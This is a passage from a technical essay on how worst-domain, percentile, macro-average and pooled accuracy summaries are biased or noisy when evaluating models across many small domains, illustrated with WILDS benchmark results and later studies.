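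The bias also differs between models, and it is largest for models that are equally accurate in every domain. Suppose a second classifier is 90% accurate at 49 cameras and 70% accurate at the last. Its lowest score will usually come from that last camera and will average just under 70%, while the lowest score of the classifier above averages about 67%. The first classifier will therefore usually have the lower worst-camera score on this test set, even though its true worst-camera accuracy is 10 points higher.

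### Comparing the standard errors

The minimum is also the noisiest of the summaries. The next table assumes 100 domains with 50 images each and a true accuracy of 80% in each, again with a normal approximation.

| Summary | True value | Expected measured value | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy or macro average | 80% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Tenth percentile | 80% | 73% | 1.0 |
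| Average of the 10 worst domains | 80% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Worst domain | 80% | 66% | 2.4 |

The tenth percentile and the worst-10 average are much steadier than the minimum, but both are still far too low. A small standard error does not rule out this bias, because repeating the test with fresh images would reproduce it.

Pooled accuracy and the macro average have equal standard errors only because these domains are the same size. For Model A at the five sites of the earlier example, the standard error is 0.3 points for pooled accuracy, 0.8 for the macro average, 1.9 for the average of the two worst sites and 3.5 for the worst site. Site 5 has only 200 of the 10,000 images but causes three quarters of the sampling variance in the macro average. Worst-site accuracy has almost no bias here, because Site 5's 40% is so far below the other sites that sampling error is very unlikely to change which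 site scores lowest.

Some of the rankings in that example are less secure than they looked. Model C beat Model B at Site 5 by 72% to 66%, which is 12 images out of 200. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the lead could easily be luck. (Models tested on the same images often make the same mistakes, which would make the comparison more precise.)

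All these figures describe uncertainty about accuracy at the five tested sites. If those sites are a sample from a larger population, the macro average is a far less certain estimate of accuracy across that population. Its standard error is then the standard deviation across sites divided by $\sqrt{5}$, or nearly 10 points for Model A, and more images from the same five sites would barely reduce it.

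### Subtracting noise from the variance

Noise makes equal domains look unequal. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the variance and the gap between the best and worst group. All six that they simulated were too high on average. For the variance they give the exact error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat V\right] = V + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \text{SE}(\hat a_d)^2 .$$

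Here $\hat V$ and $V$ are the measured and true variances, both with $D-1$ instead of $D$ in the denominator. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. The true variance is zero, but the expected measured variance is 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Comparing spread along different attributes is therefore risky. A model may look more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age groups only because the language groups are smaller.

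The formula can be used to correct $\hat V$ by estimating each domain's squared standard error as $\hat a_d(1-\hat a_d)/n_d$, averaging these estimates and subtracting the average from $\hat V$. Lum and colleagues set negative results to zero. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became popular in meta-analysis, where researchers want to know how much the results of medical trials vary beyond sampling error.

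Computing a confidence interval for the corrected variance is harder. The usual method is the bootstrap, which redraws the test examples at random many times and recalculates the statistic each time. Each redraw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so the correction has to subtract both. In the simulation with equal groups, the nominal 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true value in 1,000 trials when only one was subtracted. Subtracting both raised the coverage to 99.7%.

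The correction can change a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on census records and compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identifies, across age groups and across racial groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by both age and race, but the corrected intervals included zero.

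### How much of the Amazon gap is real

These effects combine in a real benchmark, the Amazon reviews in WILDS, which include 75 reviews from each test user. Koh and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.9% for the standard ERM model and a tenth-percentile accuracy of 53.8% across users. Accuracy for individual users ranges from 12% to 100%.

Koh and colleagues compared the observed tenth-percentile accuracy across users with a binomial baseline, in which every user has the same true accuracy of 71.9% and measured accuracies differ only by chance. The baseline's tenth percentile is 65.4%. The observed figure is much lower, so chance alone cannot explain the differences between users.

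It is tempting to divide the 18.1-point gap between the average and the tenth percentile into 6.5 points of luck and 11.6 points of real difference. That understates the real part, because independent sources of spread add up in squares. If both are roughly normal, the real gap is about

$$\sqrt{18.1^2 - 6.5^2} \approx 16.9 \text{ points},$$

which puts the true tenth percentile near 55%. Noise has lowered the reported figure by only about one point.

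A general result for percentiles of noisy measurements gives the same answer. Jochmans and Weidner (2018), in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, show that if the true values are normally distributed, the error in a percentile is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{true variance}} \cdot (\text{percentile} - \text{mean}).$$

For the Amazon users, the figures above imply a standard deviation of about 5 points from noise and about 13 points in true accuracy, so the error in the percentile is about $-1.2$ points. The error is small because the real differences between users are much larger than the noise. If users were nearly alike, 75 reviews each would give a badly misleading percentile.

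The normal distribution is a rough assumption for accuracies that average 72% and range from 12% to 100%. Jochmans and Weidner also offer a correction that doesn't need this assumption. It splits each user's reviews into two halves and computes the tenth-percentile accuracy across users in each half. Halving the data doubles both the noise variance and the bias, so subtracting the mean of the two half-sample percentiles from twice the full-sample percentile removes most of the bias.

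A real gap may have a cause other than the model. Koh and colleagues point out that some people write reviews that reveal little about the stars they gave, and no model could predict those ratings accurately.

The number of reviews also limits how finely the metric can distinguish algorithms. With 75 reviews, a user's accuracy can only be a multiple of 1/75, or 1.33 percentage points. The tenth percentile is one user's accuracy, so in a single run it can be 53.33% (40 reviews right) or 54.67% (41 right), but nothing in between. Koh and colleagues report averages over three runs of 53.8% for ERM and 53.3% for group DRO, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.0. These numbers fit only one pattern, in which ERM scored 40, 40 and 41 and group DRO scored 40 every time, so the algorithms differ by one review in one of three runs. Group DRO's standard deviation of 0.0 shows only that its three runs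 fell on the same multiple of 1/75, not that the estimate is highly precise.

### What happens as groups multiply

Mussard and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy becomes a poor guide as the number of groups grows. Their Stylized Meta-Album contains photographs redrawn in visual styles such as clouds or Chinese painting. They combined $K$ classes with $K$ styles, for $K$ from 2 to 12, and treated each class-style pair as a group, giving 4 to 144 groups.

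SUBG is a method that discards training examples until all groups are the same size. On a set of textures, its worst-group accuracy fell from 54% with 4 groups to 33% with 16 and 4% with 64. On some of the smaller datasets, most methods scored at or near zero on the worst group, even though accuracy over all groups remained fairly high. Scores so close to zero make it hard to tell good methods from bad ones.

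Mussard and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. If the group accuracies are independent draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they put the expected minimum at

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\log K^2} .$$

The formula gives the right direction but overstates the fall. For normal draws, the expected minimum approaches the formula's value only as the number of groups becomes very large. With 4 groups, the formula gives a drop of 1.7 standard deviations instead of the correct 1.0, and with 144 groups it gives 3.2 instead of 2.6.

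The formula's $\sigma$ also includes both sampling noise and real differences between groups. A larger collection of groups is more likely to contain a hard one, in which case a low minimum is correct. Noise alone cannot explain the texture result. Each texture group has at most about 36 test images, but if all 64 groups had a true accuracy of 60%, the lowest would score about 41% on average, far above the observed 4%.

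Raising $K$ also makes the task harder, because the model must choose among as many as eight textures instead of two. The fall isn't steady either. On airplanes, SUBG's worst-group accuracy rose from 53% with 4 groups to 69% with 16, then dropped to 21% with 64. On birds, it was 84% with both 4 and 64 groups. Mussard and colleagues are right that a minimum over many small groups is fragile, but their data don't show how much of the fall is an artifact.

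### Testing a single small domain

Sometimes the question is about one domain, such as a small clinic whose score looks low. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores from small groups are hard to compare because they change in large steps. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a 41% chance of scoring at least 80% on 4 test images, because it has to get all four right. With 5 images it can miss one, so the chance rises to 74%.

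Their MATCH test (Metric Alignment Trial for Checking Homogeneity) measures how unusual a score would be if the small group had the same true performance as a reference group. For accuracy this is a binomial probability. If the reference accuracy is $p$ and the model gets $k$ of the group's $n$ images right, the chance of a score this low or lower is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} .$$

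In one worked example, the reference accuracy is 75% and a group of 100 examples scores 80%. If the group's true accuracy were also 75%, it would score lower than 80% about 90% of the time by chance.

The test suits a domain chosen before anyone has seen the scores. Suppose a camera scores 34 out of 50, or 68%, and the reference is 80%. A camera with a true accuracy of 80% would score this low 3% of the time, so the result looks like evidence of a problem. But if a researcher picked that camera because it scored lowest of 50, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of 50 cameras with 80% accuracy would score 68% or less, which is 79%. The test also treats the reference accuracy as exact, so the reference group needs to be large.

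### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of examples per domain. For the CivilComments dataset, Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the test set and ensured that each of the 16 groups had at least 500 comments, which keeps each group's standard error below 2.3 points. To reach that minimum, they merged small identities, putting comments that mention Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist or atheist identities into a single category of other religions. A toxicity filter that fails only on comments about Hindus could still look acceptable on the merged category. They also dropped mental illness as an identity for lack of data, noting that accuracy on it seemed higher than on the other groups. In the Amazon data, the 75-review minimum excludes occasional reviewers, so the tenth percentile describes heavy reviewers.

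Each domain needs a large sample when there are many domains. For 50 domains with the same true accuracy of 80%, keeping the bias of the minimum below 2 points takes about 2,000 images per domain. Medical datasets are rarely that large. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients with 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity. Nearly half the combinations have fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients are Hispanic women over 80. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of methods for protecting patient subgroups, also reported that its estimates were imprecise and that it may have lacked the power to detect differences between methods.

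Another option is to keep the minimum but attach an interval that accounts for how it was chosen. The ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. In the example of 50 equal cameras with 50 photographs each, that interval around the lowest score misses the true accuracy of 80% in about half of all test sets, instead of one in twenty. Statisticians call the opposite case the *winner's curse*, where the best performer in a noisy contest usually looks better than it is.

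The Bonferroni correction, the oldest, widens every domain's interval until all of them are likely to contain the true accuracies at once, so the interval for the lowest domain is valid too. With 50 cameras and a lowest score of 66%, that interval runs from 44% to 88%, compared with 53% to 79% for the ordinary interval. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a method that can give narrower intervals because it mostly ignores candidates with no realistic chance of being the extreme one. Their method is for the highest value, but it works for the lowest if the signs are reversed. If one domain is far below the rest, its interval is almost as narrow as the ordinary one. For the 50 equal cameras, the interval is as wide as Bonferroni's because any of them could be the worst.

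Zrnic and Fithian's method can also produce a list of domains that may be the true worst, and when all domains are equally large, the same interval covers the true minimum. Other approaches give up some certainty about which domain to report. A researcher can use half the images to find the lowest-scoring domain and the other half to measure it. This removes the bias for that domain, but the researcher may pick the wrong one. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add randomness to the selection and obtain shorter intervals than existing methods. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the value of the selected option or to select the best one. The main danger of a valid but wide interval is that a hurried reader may take it as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when it runs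 from 44% to 88% and is compatible with a serious failure.

*Shrinkage* pulls each noisy score toward a more stable one. Briscoe and colleagues do this by adding imaginary examples at the reference group's accuracy. For accuracy, their method reduces to

$$\tilde a_d = \frac{n_d\,\hat a_d + \lambda\, a_{\text{ref}}}{n_d + \lambda},$$

where $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy on all other groups and $\lambda$ is the number of added examples, for which values from 5 to 20 worked well. They tested the method by repeatedly drawing small samples from groups in criminal-risk and income data. The smoothed scores were closer on average to the full-group scores in every experiment.

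Smoothing overstates the accuracy of small domains that really are bad. If a clinic with 10 patients scores 40%, the others score 80% and $\lambda$ is 10, the smoothed score is 60%, which hides half of the shortfall. With 200 patients it would be 42%. The gap between groups was smaller in Briscoe and colleagues' risk data, where accuracy was 62% for Black defendants and 70% for everyone else. Herlihy and colleagues use a more selective form of shrinkage, a regression that predicts a group's performance from its attributes and so relies mostly on data from related groups. An estimate for elderly Hispanic women can draw on other elderly patients and other women. The regression was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small groups, but a problem specific to one combination of attributes would still be hard to detect with only six patients.

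Shrunken scores also misrepresent the whole distribution because they are too close together, whereas raw scores are too spread out. Jochmans and Weidner note that shrinkage improves the individual estimates without giving a better estimate of their spread. In the Amazon data, under the same normal approximation as before, the tenth percentile of optimally shrunken accuracies would be about 56%, compared with an estimated true value of 55% and a reported value of 53.8%.

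Mussard and colleagues proposed a worst-$M$ average because it reduces the influence of any single unlucky domain. In the table of 100 equal domains, it had half the standard error of the minimum but still about two-thirds of its bias. It can also hide a complete failure in one domain. If a model is 0% accurate at one clinic and 80% accurate at each of the nine next-worst, its worst-10 average is 72%.

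## The same models scored in several ways on natural shifts

Koh and colleagues published several scores for each of their 2021 WILDS baselines, so different summaries can be compared for the same trained models on real data. They trained networks that were standard at the time with ERM, group DRO, *CORAL* and *IRM*. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. IRM penalizes features that would need a different linear classifier in each domain. Stronger models have since outperformed these networks, but the scores still show how much a ranking depends on the summary.

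Scores vary from one training run to the next, so a change of rank between two algorithms may be luck. If the algorithms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $r$ runs each, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{r}} .$$

By the usual 5% criterion, a difference should be at least 2.8 standard errors with three runs each, or 2.3 with five. A reversal of rank consists of two differences in opposite directions, and it is convincing only if both pass. (This test covers luck in training. It ignores luck in which images ended up in the test set.)

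### Satellite images by region

FMoW models sort satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. Koh and colleagues trained them on images from before 2013, then tested them on other images from the same period and on images from 2016 onward. The table gives ERM's accuracy in percent. The macro averages and standard deviations are calculated from the five regional scores.

| | Before 2013 | 2016 onward | Change |
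|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| **Pooled accuracy** | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |
| **Macro average** | 63.5 | 51.6 | −11.9 |
| **Worst region** | 58.3 | 32.3 | −26.0 |
| **Standard deviation** | 5.0 | 9.8 | +4.8 |

Accuracy collapsed in Africa and fell far less in the other regions, but the 6.7-point drop in pooled accuracy looks like a mild, general decline.

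The macro average hides Africa's low accuracy almost as well as pooled accuracy does. At 51.6%, it is only 1.4 points lower, and a model that was right 51.6% of the time in every region would have the same score. Judging from the regional figures, about 12% of the later images come from Africa. The macro average raises Africa's weight to 20%, but the other 80% still goes to four regions that score between 55% and 59%. Comparing the two periods helps a little, because the macro average fell almost twice as much as pooled accuracy. A reader still could not tell whether accuracy had fallen sharply in one region or slightly in all five.

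The standard deviation nearly doubled because of Africa. Without Africa, the later figure would be 1.5 points. The worst-region score shows the problem most clearly, but it understates Africa's decline. Its 26-point drop compares Europe, which had the lowest accuracy before the shift, with Africa, which had the lowest after it. Africa had the second-highest accuracy before the shift, and its own accuracy fell by 36.8 points.

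No summary of the pre-2013 scores could have predicted this, because those scores showed no problem in Africa. The first sign appeared in the validation images from 2013 to 2016, but pooled accuracy mostly hid it. Pooled accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than on validation images from the training period (59.5% against 61.2%), while worst-region accuracy was 10.3 points lower (48.9% against 59.2%).

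When Koh and colleagues kept the training set the same size but took half of it from later years, worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the later African images aren't simply too hard. Pooled accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 57.4%. Scarce training data can't be the whole explanation for the low accuracy in Africa, since Oceania also has few images and does well. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure differs more from that of the data-rich regions and may have changed more over the period. They also note that Africa has a different mix of land-use types from other regions.

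The four algorithms compare as follows on the later images, with standard deviations over three runs in parentheses where Koh and colleagues report them.

| | Pooled accuracy | Macro average | Worst region | Spread across regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0 (0.6) | 51.6 | 32.3 (1.3) | 9.8 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 (0.5) | 50.7 | 30.8 (0.8) | 10.1 |
| IRM | 50.8 (0.1) | 49.1 | 30.0 (1.4) | 9.6 |
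| CORAL | 50.5 (0.4) | 49.2 | 31.7 (1.2) | 8.8 |

ERM has the highest accuracy on every measure. CORAL ranks last on pooled accuracy but second in the worst region, ahead of group DRO and IRM, though neither reversal is convincing. CORAL trails group DRO by 4.5 standard errors on pooled accuracy, but its 0.9-point lead in the worst region is only about one standard error. CORAL and IRM differ by less than two standard errors on both measures.

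CORAL also has the lowest spread across regions, but it is less accurate than ERM in all five, by 0.6 points in Africa and by 2.4 to 3.1 points in the others. Its spread is low because it loses more accuracy in the regions where ERM does well, so low variance is misleading here, as expected from the algebra.

Koh and colleagues used years as the training domains for this dataset, so Group DRO minimized the loss on the worst year without accounting for region. This may explain its poor result in Africa.

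### Reviews by user

All reviewers in the Amazon test set are absent from the training data. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| | Average accuracy | Tenth percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) | 18.1 |
| CORAL | 71.1 (0.3) | 52.9 (0.8) | 18.2 |
| IRM | 70.5 (0.3) | 52.4 (0.8) | 18.1 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 (0.5) | 53.3 (0.0) | 16.7 |

Group DRO is last of the four on average accuracy and second on the tenth percentile. The evidence for this reversal is weak, although it is what one would hope to see from an algorithm designed to protect the worst-served users. Group DRO trails CORAL by 1.1 points on average accuracy, or 3.3 standard errors. Its 0.4-point lead over CORAL on the tenth percentile is less than one standard error and amounts to a single review in one of three runs. Neither difference between Group DRO and IRM passes the test.

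Koh and colleagues also scored the models on a validation set of new reviewers and on two sets from reviewers in the training data. On all three, group DRO again has the lowest average accuracy of the four, and its tenth-percentile accuracy ranks second twice and ties for second once. So the pattern is probably not due to which reviewers are in the test set. It could still be due to chance in training, because all the scores come from the same trained models.

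Group DRO's tenth-percentile accuracy is half a point below ERM's, so it doesn't help the worst-served groups. It has the smallest gap between average and tenth-percentile accuracy because its average is even further below ERM's, by 1.9 points.

The gap between average and tenth-percentile accuracy is nearly as large for reviewers in the training data as for new ones. For familiar reviewers, ERM averages 74.7% with a tenth percentile of 57.3%, a gap of 17.4 points. For new reviewers, both scores are about three points lower and the gap is 18.1 points. A developer who tested only on familiar reviewers would therefore have found most of the gap, provided the report included a percentile.

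### Comments by group

CivilComments is the only one of these four datasets with a clear reversal. ERM classifies 92.2% of all comments correctly, the best pooled accuracy of any algorithm tested, but only 56.0% in its worst group. Group DRO has a pooled accuracy of 89.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 70.0%. Over five runs each, ERM's pooled lead is about 10 standard errors and its worst-group deficit is about 8. Switching from ERM to group DRO adds about 3,100 errors on the 133,782 test comments but raises worst-group accuracy by 14 points.

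Most of that gain is possible without a worst-group objective. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training, worst-group accuracy reached 69.2%, statistically indistinguishable from group DRO's 70.0%.

They also published all 16 group accuracies for a simpler version of group DRO, which balances only toxic against non-toxic comments:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
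|---|---|---|
| Male | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Female | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| LGBTQ | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| Christian | 92.6 | 69.2 |
| Muslim | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| Other religions | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Black | 72.2 | 79.6 |
| White | 73.4 | 78.8 |

This model's pooled accuracy is 90.2%, and 15 of the 16 groups fall below it. The macro average over the groups is 78.4%. Unlike on FMoW, this average would have revealed the problem, because the weakness is widespread rather than confined to one domain in five. The pooled figure is so much higher because non-toxic comments far outnumber toxic ones. The group sizes also imply that at least 46% of the test comments mention none of the eight identities.

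The table also shows why it helps to split the groups by label. The model classifies 90.4% of all comments that mention Christians correctly, but it misses 31% of the toxic ones. For comments that mention Black people, it leans towards over-flagging and marks 28% of the harmless ones as toxic.

### Camera traps and rare species

For the iWildCam photos, Koh and colleagues report pooled accuracy and macro F1 at 48 cameras that supplied no training data.

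| | Pooled accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 73.3 (4.3) | 32.8 (0.1) |
| Group DRO | 72.7 (2.0) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| ERM | 71.6 (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| IRM | 59.8 (3.7) | 15.1 (4.9) |

On new photos from the training cameras, ERM has an accuracy of 75.7% and a macro F1 of 47.0. On new cameras, its accuracy is 4 points lower and its macro F1 is 16 points lower. Group DRO ranks above ERM on accuracy and below it on macro F1, but only the macro F1 difference is real. That difference is 7.1 points, or 5 standard errors, while the 1.1-point difference in accuracy is well within the noise.

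Which cameras look harder can depend on the measure. ERM has lower accuracy at the 32 validation cameras (62.7%) than at the test cameras, but higher macro F1 (37.4). Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the species present and in the share of empty photos.

A low macro F1 indicates that a model handles some species badly. In *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025), an off-the-shelf image classifier was right on 62% of camera-trap photos but had a macro F1 of only 0.28. It identified 48 of the 90 species at least 90% of the time and never identified 26 others. Average recall across species was therefore at least 48%, so the low F1 must also reflect many false alarms, such as common animals that the classifier mistook for rare ones.

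Neither column in the table above shows whether a model fails on photos from a particular camera. Cameras in the dataset supplied between 1 and 8,494 photos each, with a median of 194, and the test set contains 42,791 photos. If a model got all 194 photos from a median camera wrong, its pooled accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point.

A few photos can change macro F1 much more if they show a rare species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) tests four models on photos of British wildlife. Muntjac deer and red squirrels appear in three photos each, and every model scores an F1 of zero on both. The best model, DeepFaune-UK v1.3, has an accuracy of 90.6% and a macro F1 of 78.6%. The 95% interval for its macro F1 runs from 77.5% up to 92.3% because more than a third of the random resamples contain no muntjac or no red squirrels.

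*Standing on Open Shoulders* calculates one interval for accuracy by resampling photo sequences and another by resampling whole contributors. For DeepFaune v1.5.0, which has an accuracy of 56.5%, the sequence interval is 55% to 58% and the contributor interval is 40% to 72%. The wider contributor interval suggests that accuracy varies greatly from one contributor to another, which neither overall accuracy nor macro F1 would show. For DeepFaune-UK v1.3, the contributor interval is only 88.9% to 92.4%.

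Sometimes all the scores agree. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a model for African wildlife has an accuracy of 90.1% and a macro F1 of 90.2% on photos from new datasets. Its accuracy ranges from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland. This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on one habitat, but each habitat is a broad domain, so low accuracy at a single camera could go unnoticed.

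### Scores and reporting since 2021

According to the WILDS website, version 2.0 of the benchmark added unlabeled data and left the labeled data and metrics unchanged, so older results remain comparable. Wizwand, a website that collects published scores, gives a rough, incomplete picture of progress. The top macro F1 on its list *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* is 46.0, from a large 2022 model, compared with 31.0 for the original ERM baseline. On *AMAZON-WILDS*, the top tenth-percentile accuracy is 56%, only about two points above the baseline.

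For satellite images, *Land use classification on WILDS-FMoW v1.0 (test)* lists a 2022 variant of Meta-Distillation of MoE as having the highest worst-region accuracy, 36.8%, with an average accuracy of 50.6%. ERM has a worst-region accuracy of 32.3% and an average of 53.0%. The list doesn't include variation between runs. If the variant's were similar to ERM's, with three runs each, both differences would pass the test, and the variant would really be worse than ERM on average but better in Africa.

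Small differences between algorithms on these datasets should be interpreted cautiously for another reason. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to the training settings improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. It also found that validation scores only weakly predict test scores on iWildCam, and that models need to be selected separately for each metric.

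Recent papers report different metrics. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) gives pooled accuracy on both FMoW and iWildCam instead of the official metrics. It also describes the FMoW test set as about 72,000 images from 17 held-out countries, whereas the test set in the original benchmark has 22,108 images from all five regions.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses macro F1 on iWildCam. On FMoW, it reports pooled accuracy before the time shift and worst-region accuracy after it. For the 2021 ERM model, those figures would be 59.7% and 32.3%. Of the 27.4-point difference, 6.7 points are the drop in pooled accuracy under the time shift, and the other 20.7 come from switching to worst-region accuracy. Readers could easily mistake the whole difference for the effect of time.

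The five regions are a coarse division. *OT on the Map* (2026), a study of geographic shifts, replaces them with the 25 countries or regions that have the most training images, because conditions vary so much within a continent.

### Three summaries and three verdicts in the LADDER study

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports pooled, macro-averaged and worst-domain scores together. Its method, LADDER, fits a separate classifier for each training domain. At test time, it compares the visual style of the unlabeled test images with that of each training domain and gives more weight to classifiers from similar domains. A rival method, ARM-CML, has a second network summarize the unlabeled test images and feeds that summary to the classifier.

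Jiang and colleagues trained every method themselves, with a different network from the 2021 FMoW baselines and with only 64 of iWildCam's 243 training cameras. Their scores are therefore comparable with each other but not with the earlier tables. On FMoW, over five runs each:

| | Pooled accuracy | Macro average | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 50.2 (0.3) | 49.1 (0.5) | 31.5 (0.7) |
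| ARM-CML | 47.9 (0.4) | 46.3 (0.8) | 29.5 (1.5) |
| ERM | 46.7 (1.0) | 45.5 (1.3) | 30.7 (1.9) |

LADDER beats ERM by 3.5 points on pooled accuracy and 3.6 on the macro average, both far more than the noise. In the worst region its lead is 0.8 points, less than one standard error. The gains in both averages therefore came almost entirely from regions that were already doing better. ARM-CML and ERM rank in opposite orders on pooled and worst-region accuracy, but the worst-region difference is again only about one standard error.

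The summaries differ more on iWildCam. The third column is the mean accuracy over cameras with at least 50 test photos, which Jiang and colleagues call the filtered average.

| | Pooled accuracy | Macro F1 | Filtered average | Worst camera with 50+ photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 61.7 (1.8) | 11.6 (0.7) | 50.0 (0.8) | 1.0 (1.7) |
| ARM-CML | 54.1 (1.0) | 14.7 (0.6) | 49.5 (0.8) | 1.8 (1.8) |
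| ERM | 42.3 (5.5) | 11.2 (1.4) | 33.3 (7.6) | 0.2 (0.4) |

LADDER beats ARM-CML by 7.6 points on pooled accuracy, loses by 3.1 on macro F1 and ties on the filtered average. The first two differences are each about 8 standard errors, so this reversal is as well supported as the one on CivilComments. Which method is better depends on whether the user cares more about the typical photo or about rare species. For someone who wants to know how well a camera will work at a new site, the data show no difference between the two methods.

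Jiang and colleagues adopted the filtered average because all 12 methods they tested tied on worst-camera accuracy, scoring 0% in every run. This was partly because some cameras have only a few photos. The filter keeps 35 of the original test set's 48 cameras and 42,477 of its photos. The 13 cameras it drops have only 314 photos in total, an average of 24 each.

Small samples explain only part of the problem, however. Among the 35 cameras that remain, the worst one still averages below 2% for every method. If a camera's true accuracy were 20%, the chance of getting at most one of 50 independent photos right would be about 1 in 5,000. Camera-trap photos come in bursts, so 50 of them may show just a few animals, which makes the real chance higher. Still, these models very likely fail almost completely at some cameras, and an average of 50% doesn't show this.

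The filtered average also depends on the minimum number of photos required per camera. LADDER scores 51.5% with a minimum of 25, 50.0% with 50, 47.8% with 100 and 51.6% with 200. Each step changes its score by more than its half-point lead over ARM-CML, although ARM-CML's score would change too.

Jiang and colleagues' appendix contains a more informative figure than the minimum, the number of larger cameras at which a method gets every photo wrong. Averaged over runs, it ranges from 0.2 to 5.2 out of 35, so it separates methods whose minimum accuracies are similarly poor. For example, two variants of LADDER have filtered averages of 48.2% and 48.3%. The former, which weights the classifiers separately for each photo, fails completely at 0.2 cameras on average, while the latter, which uses the same weights for all photos from a camera, does so at 1.8.

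## Whether the summaries agree across hundreds of models

The tables so far each compare a few algorithms. Plots of hundreds or thousands of models show whether two summaries tend to rise together.

### Average and worst-region accuracy on FMoW

Miller and colleagues made two plots of 162 models that classify FMoW satellite images, from random forests that work directly on pixels to neural networks pretrained on ImageNet. The horizontal axis of both plots is pooled accuracy on images from before 2013. The vertical axis is pooled accuracy on images from 2016 onward in one plot and worst-region accuracy on those images in the other. After the probit transform, a straight line accounts for at least 98% of the variation in the vertical scores in each plot ($R^2 \geq 0.98$). The researchers left out models with less than 10% accuracy, whose scores are mostly noise.

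Two scores that both follow a third this closely must also follow each other. If their correlations with the third score are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the correlation between them is at least

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} .$$

Both $R^2$ values are 0.98, so this comes to 0.96. Pooled and worst-region accuracy therefore rank this wide range of models in nearly the same order.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory that helps to explain the agreement. In their model, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of inputs, and the shift moves and stretches the clouds. A linear classifier's probit accuracy after the shift is then roughly a fixed multiple of its probit accuracy before. They apply this to one shifted distribution, but suppose that each region $d$ has its own positive multiple $s_d$:

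$$\Phi^{-1}(a_d) \approx s_d\, \Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ID}}).$$

A model with higher ID accuracy is then more accurate in every region, so pooled accuracy, the macro average and worst-region accuracy must all rank the models in the same order. Variance across regions can rank them differently. With multiples of 1 and 0.5, for example, a rise in ID accuracy from 69% to 84% raises accuracy from 69% to 84% in one region and from 60% to 69% in the other, so the gap between them grows from 9 points to 15.

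### What a tight trend leaves open

A correlation doesn't measure the level or slope of the scores. Suppose three models have average accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60%, and worst-region accuracies of 24%, 28% and 32%. The correlation is 1, yet the gap widens from 16 points to 28. Pooled and worst-region accuracy can therefore rank models similarly on FMoW even though ERM's pooled accuracy is 53.0% and its worst-region accuracy is 32.3%.

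Two summaries can also rank models with similar scores differently even when $R^2$ is high. The typical distance from the line is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the scores, or 14% of it when $R^2$ is 0.98. If worst-region accuracy had a hypothetical standard deviation of 8 points across models, a typical model would lie about 1.1 points off the line, ignoring the probit transform. That is about half the 2.3-point range of worst-region scores among the four WILDS baselines on FMoW.

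The fit looks so good partly because the models' scores vary so widely. If the scores predicted by the line had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same scatter around the line would give an $R^2$ of 0.44. Someone choosing between two modern networks is closer to this second case.

Worst-region accuracy may also follow the trend less closely than pooled accuracy does. Miller and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, training time and amount of training data for three types of model. They report an $R^2$ above 0.99 for pooled accuracy but only above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy. The typical distance from the line would be 10% of the standard deviation at an $R^2$ of 0.99 and 30% at 0.91.

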